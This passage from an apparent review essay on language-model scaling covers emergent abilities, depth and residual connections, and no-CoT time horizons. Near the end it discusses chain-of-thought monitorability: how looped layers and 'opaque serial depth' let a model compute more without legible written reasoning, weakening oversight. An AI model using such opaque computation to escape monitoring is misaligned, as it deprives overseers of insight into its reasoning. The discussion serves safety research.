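Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes about two more and adds 80 points. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row answers one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero and seem to have no ability.

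Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model scores zero whether it gives the right one a probability of 20% or 49%, but gets the full mark at 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, scores jumped when the researchers required an exact match, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were right more often than chance.

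They then looked at the jumps others had reported on BIG-bench. Over 92% appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match or multiple choice. This is weaker evidence that the scoring caused the jumps than it seems if most of the tasks used those methods anyway. But for LaMDA they could rescore the same multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

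Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that classify images of handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly, a new ability seemed to appear suddenly. They concluded that some of the reported jumps in language models were artefacts, but did not rule out that language models can gain abilities suddenly.

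### What survives smoother scoring

Someone using a model often needs the whole answer to be right. If an argument has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole argument will be right 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will be right 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and an author can find and fix some of them, but a science paper whose conclusion depends on every step still has a threshold of this kind. The threshold matters even when accuracy per step improves smoothly, though someone who measures the error rate per step might see it coming.

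We can also use the formula to test the objection on GPT-3's three-digit sums. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the published scores imply that the model got about 18% of digits right at 1.3 billion parameters, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. These estimates are rough because many of the answers have four digits. The curve is gentler than the original, but it still rises quite sharply after 6.7 billion parameters.

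Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked six of the BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss on the correct answers fell while accuracy was still flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But in the three multiple-choice tasks, as models grew, they at first gave higher average log-probabilities to both the right and the wrong options, because their probabilities became less extreme. The log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at about the size where accuracy rose, so the smooth early improvement in those tasks was not progress in telling right answers from wrong ones.

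*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews research on how models work internally. It accepts that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during a single training run.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Jumps come at different sizes in different model families partly because size is only one of the things that determine how well a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their loss. They trained over 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests.

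At the same loss, a small model trained on a lot of text scored about the same as a large one trained on less. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were harder: exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

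Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which started to improve before the threshold, but they warn that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. That weakens the evidence from LaMDA. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the improvement was more gradual than sudden.

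The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the same link between loss and ability across different designs, as long as the training text stayed the same. The link may not hold when the text changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in how well they did on tasks.

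If such thresholds are common, a series of ever larger models that all fail at research is weaker evidence that size doesn't help, and so weaker support for Yudkowsky's view. Models below a threshold all score the same, however close they are to it, so every model in the series could fail even if a slightly larger one would succeed. The results also don't show that every task has a threshold within reach.

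### The part played by chance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when researchers train the same model many times with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the models write each answer starting from its last digit and gave them markers showing which digits belonged together. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds.

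The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that hardly could, although models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. The two groups remained when the team replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

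Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change look like a jump. If models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill, a company that trains one of each might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. Another company, using different random seeds, might place the threshold one size earlier or later.

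Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues used existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the parameters of each model's last attention layer and output stage with random numbers, then trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture consistently scored around 25% or above.

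Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the main difference between copies was whether they had relearned to answer in the required format. This is a more basic skill than the language understanding the test is named for, and it may explain some of the jumps that others have found on MMLU.

The results partly support both sides. As Wei and colleagues argued, one model can have a skill that a slightly smaller one lacks entirely. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that something changes smoothly with scale, but in these experiments it is the chance of learning the skill, and continuous scoring does not remove the gap between models that learned it and those that did not. Zhao and colleagues also found one abrupt change. No model below a minimum size learned to add longer numbers, but some just above it did, well below the size at which most models could.

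Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behaviour in Pythia, a public series of models trained on ordinary text. They compared ten training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten runs learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply.

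The team traced the change to attention. They took the patterns of 16 attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) from a model just after the jump and inserted them into the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did, so it had lacked little more than the right attention patterns. Larger models learned this simple skill faster and more reliably, but some small models learned it too.

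These experiments used small models and mostly simple skills. They cannot show whether GPT-3 learned addition through a lucky training run, because OpenAI trained the full model only once. But they suggest that one model's failure to learn a skill is weak evidence that models of its size are too small to learn it.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which models get worse as they grow. The organizers tested 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and gave prizes to 11, all in the lowest of three prize tiers (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

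In one winning task, the model had to copy a sentence that contained a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied it faithfully, while larger ones more often corrected the mistake. GPT-4 still wrongly corrected the spelling in one example. In another winning task, the prompt gave a familiar symbol a new meaning, for instance by setting π to 462, and the model had to use that meaning in its answer.

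A third task asked whether a bet had been worth taking, given its odds and its result. In the solved examples in the prompt, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost, so the result alone was enough to predict the answer. In the final question, a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models were better at picking up the misleading pattern.

Most of these trends did not continue at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. They fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The team suggests that medium-sized models are good enough to carry out the misleading version of a task, while the largest can ignore it.

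Adding one solved example to the prompt also improved the largest model's score on all four remaining tasks. When the example included written reasoning, models of every size became almost perfect at a logic task in which they had to conclude that a claim is false because something it implies is false.

The recovery was often partial. On several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest, or was close to chance. Redefining symbols was among the four tasks that kept getting worse, and written reasoning raised the largest model's score by only about 6 points over an example without reasoning. That task requires a small-scale version of what Yudkowsky counted as depth, which is throwing away a generalization that had governed one's earlier answers. The result is from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models.

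Zhao and colleagues offer another possible explanation for scores that fall and then recover. When they widened small models trained to count, average accuracy dropped before rising again because the share of models that learned the skill dipped. The models that did learn it kept getting better as width increased.

Larger models still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that such questions make up 3.9% to 11.3% of several common benchmarks. On these questions, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. The size of the gap is partly a result of selecting questions on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a similar effect with written reasoning, on tasks designed so that models do worse the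 longer they reason.

### Forecasting scores from small models

If abilities improved smoothly with scale, a developer could train a few small models and use their scores to predict how a large one would do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for smooth improvement on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, fell, or changed direction.

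Results on the same task could also differ between studies. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, improved smoothly as loss fell, but in another they rose and fell. The two studies used some of the same training text and differed in details such as the number of answer options. On one reading test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training collections seemed better.

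Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reported a more hopeful result in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and predicted scores from training compute without first predicting the loss. A simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. This result is compatible with the 39% figure, which comes from a wider range of tasks. Forecasts work better when a developer changes only the scale and chooses benchmarks on which models improve steadily.

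*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

Poor tuning may explain some of the earlier failures. In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so tuning them badly can hide a regular trend. Even with good tuning, small errors grow the further the forecast extends.

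All these methods extend a measured trend, so they work best on benchmarks where small models get some answers right. When every small model is at chance, there is little trend to extend, as was the case for writing correct science papers in 2021.

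## Experiments that change only the number of layers

Researchers can also prove some things about layers without extrapolating from test scores. A transformer performs the same number of sequential steps for every token, but some problems need more steps as the input gets longer. A model with a fixed number of layers must therefore fail on these problems once the input is long enough. Adding layers increases the length at which the model fails, and for some problems that length grows very fast with the number of layers.

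### What extra layers make possible

Suppose a text describes eight boxes, each containing a note that names the next box to open, and asks which box you reach after following a given number of notes. Attention can look up one note per layer, so following them one at a time takes as many layers as there are notes to follow. A faster method updates the entries for all eight boxes at once.

| Starting box | After 1 note (given in the text) | After 2 notes | After 4 notes |
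|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | C | B |
| B | G | D | A |
| C | H | B | D |
| D | E | A | C |
| E | A | F | H |
| F | C | H | G |
| G | D | E | F |
| H | B | G | E |

A's note names F, so in the first round A's entry copies F's note and holds C. In the second round, A's entry copies what C's entry now holds, which is B. Each round doubles the distance covered, so the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. Ten rounds cover 1,024 notes, and twenty cover over a million.

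*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether any path leads from one point in a network to another. For any number of layers d, there is a transformer that solves this for every network of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. This limit doubles with every two extra layers, from 64 points with 32 layers to about 16,000 with 48 and about 275 billion with 96.

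Researchers think no fixed number of layers is enough to solve connectivity on networks of every size. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford et al., 2024) compares a transformer to a group of computers working in parallel and exchanging results in rounds. Every known method for solving connectivity on such computers needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no faster method exists, so the limits on transformers derived from this conjecture hold only if it is true.

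These theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may never find that setting. They also don't show that GPT-3 had too few layers for this problem, since a network of 275 billion points would not fit in any prompt.

The doubling trick works because all the notes are available at the start. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for running an arbitrary computer program, where each step may depend on the result of the one before. For such problems, twice the layers allow only about twice the steps. Written reasoning helps much more, because every token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers. A model that writes down each box as it reaches it needs only one lookup per token, however long the chain is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do anything an ordinary computer can do in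 polynomial time, if it can first write a polynomial number of tokens. For long arguments like those in science papers, writing is therefore a far more efficient way to get sequential steps than adding layers.

Whether a model learns to use extra layers also depends on its training data. In the simplified transformer that Bordelon and colleagues analysed, extra layers did not help when prompts were long and their statistical structure never changed, because the model could memorize that structure during training. The memorized solution fails when the structure changes, however many layers the model has. A model that relies on memorized structure in this way is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a shallow system.

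### Trading width for layers

Adding layers also adds parameters, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of layers make the model narrower as they make it deeper. This keeps the number of parameters about the same.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty and colleagues (2023) tested how well models handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a sentence in which a known noun plays a grammatical role it never had in training. Deeper models did better, and they kept an advantage after the researchers corrected for their lower loss. This is some of the best evidence that layers contribute something average loss does not measure. But most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and on several of the tests it soon levelled off. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so the researchers thought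 that making a model wider was often more efficient.

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers of up to about 7 billion parameters and found that beyond some point, adding layers increased the loss. The table gives their comparisons at the three largest sizes, with each model's shape written as layers × width.

| Approximate parameters | Best shape | Loss | Deeper, narrower shape | Loss |
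|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 × 1,792 | 2.82 | 80 × 1,024 | 2.98 |
| 3 billion | 40 × 2,432 | 2.52 | 72 × 1,792 | 2.68 |
| 7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 2.30 | 64 × 2,816 | 2.42 |

At the largest size, the 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms) higher than the 32-layer model's. This means that the deeper model typically gave the right token about 11% less probability. The paper gives conflicting parameter counts for this pair. Going by their shapes, the deeper model was about 7% smaller, but by the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann that would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

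Fahim and Karim conclude that the best number of layers grows as compute^0.12 and the best width as compute^0.34. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should use about 2.3 times the layers and 10 times the width. GPT-3 is 7.7 times as wide as GPT-2 and has twice as many layers, which is about what the same rule recommends, so their conclusion departs less from practice than their title suggests.

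They go further and suggest that GPT-3, with 96 layers, may be about four times too deep. That claim is weak. It comes from a formula that puts the critical number of layers at 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which gives 23 for GPT-3 but only 19 for their own best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40 layers. A different formula, in which the critical number of layers grows as width^0.44, is a much better fit to their measurements of how training corrections fade from layer to layer. If we set it to agree with the first formula at a width of 512, it gives about 62 layers for GPT-3.

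The experiments also have problems. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape, but a very deep model may need a different one. (The learning rate controls the size of the adjustments to the parameters.) At a width of 512, where they added layers and let the model grow, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. They trained each model with a single random seed, so differences this small could come partly from chance.

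Even so, other studies give some support to the direction of the result at equal size. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss except at the extremes, and a better-tuned experiment on standard transformers, described below, found that deeper, narrower models did slightly worse. None of these studies found that making a standard transformer much deeper and narrower lowers its loss.

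### What the extra layers do

Added layers would probably help more if each one carried out a new step of reasoning. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás and colleagues (2025) changed what individual layers contributed in trained models and traced the effects on later layers. They found that the second half of the layers did not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, and that the models did not use more of their depth on harder problems.

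They also compared models with different numbers of layers, by fitting a simple mathematical map from the internal numbers of one to those of the other. Layers matched best when they were the same fraction of the way through their models, so a layer halfway through a shallow model matched one halfway through a deep model. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If it had instead repeated the shallow model's work and then continued, the shallow model's last layer would have matched one in the middle of the deep model.

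*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model might use its layers. It could *compose*, with each layer building a more abstract result on the last. It could follow a smooth path towards the answer, with more layers dividing the same path into smaller, more accurate steps. Or its layers could act like an *ensemble*, a group of similar estimators whose separate errors partly cancel when added together.

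To tell these apart, the researchers treated the list of numbers that represents a token as an arrow and measured how far each layer turned it. For 99.6% of tokens in a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned the arrow a lot, while the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle. The remaining tokens stopped changing early, as easy tokens might in a model that composes, but those the researchers checked were all the first tokens of documents. In larger versions of Pythia with more layers, each middle layer turned the arrow less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive turns were also largely unrelated, which counts against a smooth path.

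The remaining explanation is that the layers act as an ensemble. Suppose each of n layers contributes an estimate with its own random error. The average squared error of their combined estimate then falls as 1/n, as it does when someone averages n noisy measurements. Near the best possible prediction, the extra loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, so it also falls as 1/n. Going from 12 layers to 24 removes half of the loss that comes from having too few layers. Going from 24 to 48 removes a quarter of the original amount, and going from 48 to 96 removes an eighth.

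Liu and colleagues found this pattern in about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. When they split the effect of model size into a term for width and a term for layers, the layer term fell as 1/n^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 on the exponent and an average fitting error of 0.4%. But DeepMind did not design its models to separate layers from width, and larger models usually have more of both. The researchers also trained small artificial networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. They could reproduce the 1/n pattern there in more than one way, so identifying the ensemble required measurements inside the models as well as the fit.

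If a model's layers act as an ensemble of similar layers, adding more is unlikely to produce depth in Yudkowsky's sense. It would make the same judgements more accurate without adding a new stage of thought. But these studies average over ordinary text, most of which doesn't need a long chain of steps, so a model could work through several dependent steps on rare, difficult tokens without changing the averages much. The first and last layers also clearly do something different from the others, and the models studied were small or are now old.

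### Whether the connections are to blame

Each layer in a standard transformer adds its output to the numbers it receives and passes the sum to the next layer. This addition is called a *residual connection*, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. This makes deep models trainable, because corrections made during training can pass straight back through the additions to the earliest layers.

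The same arrangement may be why the later layers are wasted. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that the sum keeps growing, so each later layer has less effect on it. For example, suppose every layer adds an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far. After 4 layers the sum has length 2, and the next layer turns it by about 27 degrees. After 100 layers it has length 10, and the next layer turns it by only about 6 degrees. A layer could compensate by adding a longer arrow, but standard training discourages the large parameters this requires. The layer also receives the sum rescaled to a standard length, so its input doesn't indicate how long the arrow needs to be.

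Figliolia and Millidge, at the AI company Zyphra, built a transformer that keeps the length of the sum separate from its direction, so that late layers can change the direction as much as early ones. It outperformed the standard design, and its advantage grew with the number of layers. Fahim and Karim had instead argued that the earliest layers of very deep models receive corrections too weak to learn from. Both explanations imply that the problem is how the layers are connected, and that connecting them differently might fix it.

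Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DepthBench* with ten ways of connecting layers. They kept every model at about 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of training text, varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones, and tuned the learning rate for each design.

| Connection | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention Residuals (full version) | 2.751 | 2.718 |
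| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The standard design got slightly worse as it became deeper and narrower, while two modified designs kept improving up to 70 layers. In *Attention Residuals*, each layer can draw on the output of any earlier layer instead of only the running sum. *Hyper-Connections* carries several residual streams side by side and learns how to mix them. Both designs also did better than the standard one on coding, science and mathematics texts, and their layers remained more different from one another.

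The 32-layer model with Hyper-Connections improves on the standard 16-layer model. About half of the improvement comes from adding Hyper-Connections at 16 layers and the other half from the extra depth, though neither gain is large. Most of the other designs gained little from depth, including variants of the two successful ones. In a partial repeat of the test at 1.6 billion parameters, Attention Residuals still benefited from extra layers, but Hyper-Connections no longer clearly did. Deep, narrow models also use more memory and run less efficiently on current hardware. Developers of leading models still seem to find such designs worthwhile, since two large Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related ones.

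*Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with more layers, from 8 up to 128. Its design groups layers into blocks and carries information between the blocks in a residual stream twice as wide as the one inside them. It rescales the wider stream after every block to stop its values from growing without limit. Each model had an inner width of 512 and was trained on 30 billion tokens of text. Because the width was fixed, models with more layers also had more parameters.

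In the standard design, each doubling of the layers lowered the loss by a similar amount up to 64 layers, but going to 128 helped less. The new design kept more of the benefit at 128 layers, and with eight blocks instead of four it kept almost all of it. The standard design's steady gains up to 64 layers also cast doubt on Fahim and Karim's result at the same width, where a standard model with 24 layers did worse than one with 16. They trained on 6.4 billion tokens, about a fifth as much text, and their other settings differed too. The point at which extra layers stop helping seems to depend a good deal on how a model is trained.

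The practical gain was moderate. Across a range of model sizes, a standard transformer needed 1.3 times as much compute as the new design to reach the same loss. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the new design improved average test accuracy by 1.14 points after training on 500 billion tokens. Better connections make extra layers more useful, but so far they have shifted the loss curve without changing its shape. They also change the design, which Yudkowsky's forecast held fixed.

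### What models can solve without writing anything down

Researchers test what the layers of a large commercial model can do by making it answer immediately, without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did this with dozens of benchmarks and estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to about an hour.

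Task-completion time horizons had been doubling about once a year without written reasoning ("no-CoT", or no chain of thought), and about every six months on software tasks that allow it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. If that is right, bigger models and better pretraining made the computation inside the layers steadily more capable, but accounted for less than half of the improvement people noticed.

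GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, broke the slower trend. The follow-up *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on 37 of the benchmarks, and Astra did at least as well on 33 of them. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect questions | 44 | 100 |
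| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The follow-up puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, but that range depends on the bold assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which contained too few tasks long enough to make it fail. Adding them lowered the estimate from two and a half hours, with no upper limit, to 19 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

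Astra's performance also varies more between tasks than a single number can show. On the 16 benchmarks that each give a usable estimate, its horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task that involved monitoring another AI. Its weak results on Sudoku and KenKen are roughly what the theory of layers predicts, since solving these puzzles takes many deductions that depend on earlier ones. The time humans take is a poor measure of how many dependent steps a task requires, because people can be slow for other reasons.

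In another experiment, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as meaningless filler raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The extra tokens give a model more places to calculate in parallel, but they don't lengthen the sequence of layers between the question and the answer. So Astra was limited on these problems partly by how much it could calculate in parallel.

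To test sequential steps more directly, Subramani wrote questions that require a chain of facts. In one group, the model had to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. These questions differed only in how they described the city.

| How the question described the city | GPT-5.6 Sol, % correct | GPT-6 Astra, % correct |
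|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 30 | 100 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 0 | 70 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 4 | 62 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 0 | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can chain four or five such facts and Sol two or three. Astra became less accurate with each additional link, even when the link was as easy as Einstein's birthplace. A person who knew the facts could answer within two minutes, and one more link would hardly make the question harder. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized those. However, there were only 24 questions, and each model answered most of them 20 times.

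It is hard to say how much of Astra's advantage comes from layers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of the model as a *looped transformer*, which sends its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before producing a token. The report alarmed safety researchers, because people monitor AI agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that computes more inside its layers can do the same work with less written reasoning. But the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that ordinary layers also add computation before the next token, as does making the model bigger.

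The relevant quantity is the longest chain of calculations that a model can carry out without passing through text that people can read, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures. Looping lengthens this chain, but only up to a limit. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI probably kept the number of loops low so that Astra's chain would not be much longer than those of existing models. Subramani understood Astra's chain to be within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A chain less than twice as long does not by itself explain the jump from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2.

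OpenAI's explanation emphasizes pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models solve more without written reasoning when their base model has a lower loss, and that some design changes also help. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with loss. This link is a point in favour of scale, because it connects lower loss to something closer to thinking than to fluency. But models with lower loss usually also have more layers, more parameters and better data, so the correlation can't show which of these the ability comes from.

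Subramani finds it unsatisfying to say that the model is simply more intelligent, because something specific must allow it to take more steps. Subramani suspects that the cause is looping. In an ordinary transformer, a fact stored in an early layer can't be retrieved if only a later layer computes that the fact is needed. A looped model runs the early layers again, which gives it another chance to retrieve the fact. If this is right, repeating layers would help more with chains of facts than adding the same number of new layers, and the gain would come from a change in design. Testing this would require two models with the same training and the same number of sequential steps, one with loops and one without.

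## GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3: more pretraining or more reinforcement learning

Between December 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI improved on GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, in two different ways. GPT-4.5 came mainly from a larger pretraining run. For o1 and o3, OpenAI took base models about as good as GPT-4o's and used reinforcement learning to train them to write out long reasoning before answering. Few other commercial models come so close to separating the effects of the two kinds of training, although OpenAI did not plan these releases as an experiment.

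### Scores at the same loss

In a December 2026 post, Kaplan compared the four models using the losses that OpenAI had just published and Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The figures below come from an account of that post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's scores and uncertainty ranges from its own index, where the GPT-4o score is for the August 2024 version.

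| Model | Released | Loss of base model | AECI | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (119–132) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, so it typically gave the right token about 3% more probability, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in loss, and o3 gained 22 with almost none. If each reduction in loss raised the score as much as it did for GPT-4.5, the 0.002 difference between o3 and GPT-4o would account for less than one point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that a safety limit based on loss would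 have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, measured on different text from that used for OpenAI's models. They score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

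Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, GPT-4.5 aside, came after pretraining, because its models' loss hardly changed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the loss comparison between those two models less reliable. But even after that change, Epoch AI's score rose from 129 for GPT-4o to 152 for GPT-5.2.

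The experiment has some flaws. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so two base models with equal loss may not be equally good. One could be better at mathematics without predicting that code any better. o1 and o3 also used far more computation on each answer than GPT-4.5 did, so their gains come from both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with the same reasoning training as o3, which would have shown whether the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning add together.

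The models could also be compared by compute, but OpenAI has not published the figures. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶. An estimate from late 2024 put the base model of o3 between 8 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶. That range includes the figure for GPT-4.5, so the lower loss is better evidence of GPT-4.5's stronger base model than the compute estimates are.

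### What GPT-4.5 gained

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people because o1 had come out first and scored higher, but it was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, with a score about 8 points higher in Epoch AI's data. If five points correspond to doubling the length of task a model can complete, GPT-4.5 could handle tasks about three times as long as GPT-4o could. The two models' uncertainty ranges just overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller.

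OpenAI's launch figures suggest that the extra pretraining helped most with knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%.

This fits Raschka's (2026) account in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model draw on it. Long reasoning can't help much with an obscure date that the model never learned, but it can often help a model that knows the relevant mathematics work out an answer it would not produce immediately.

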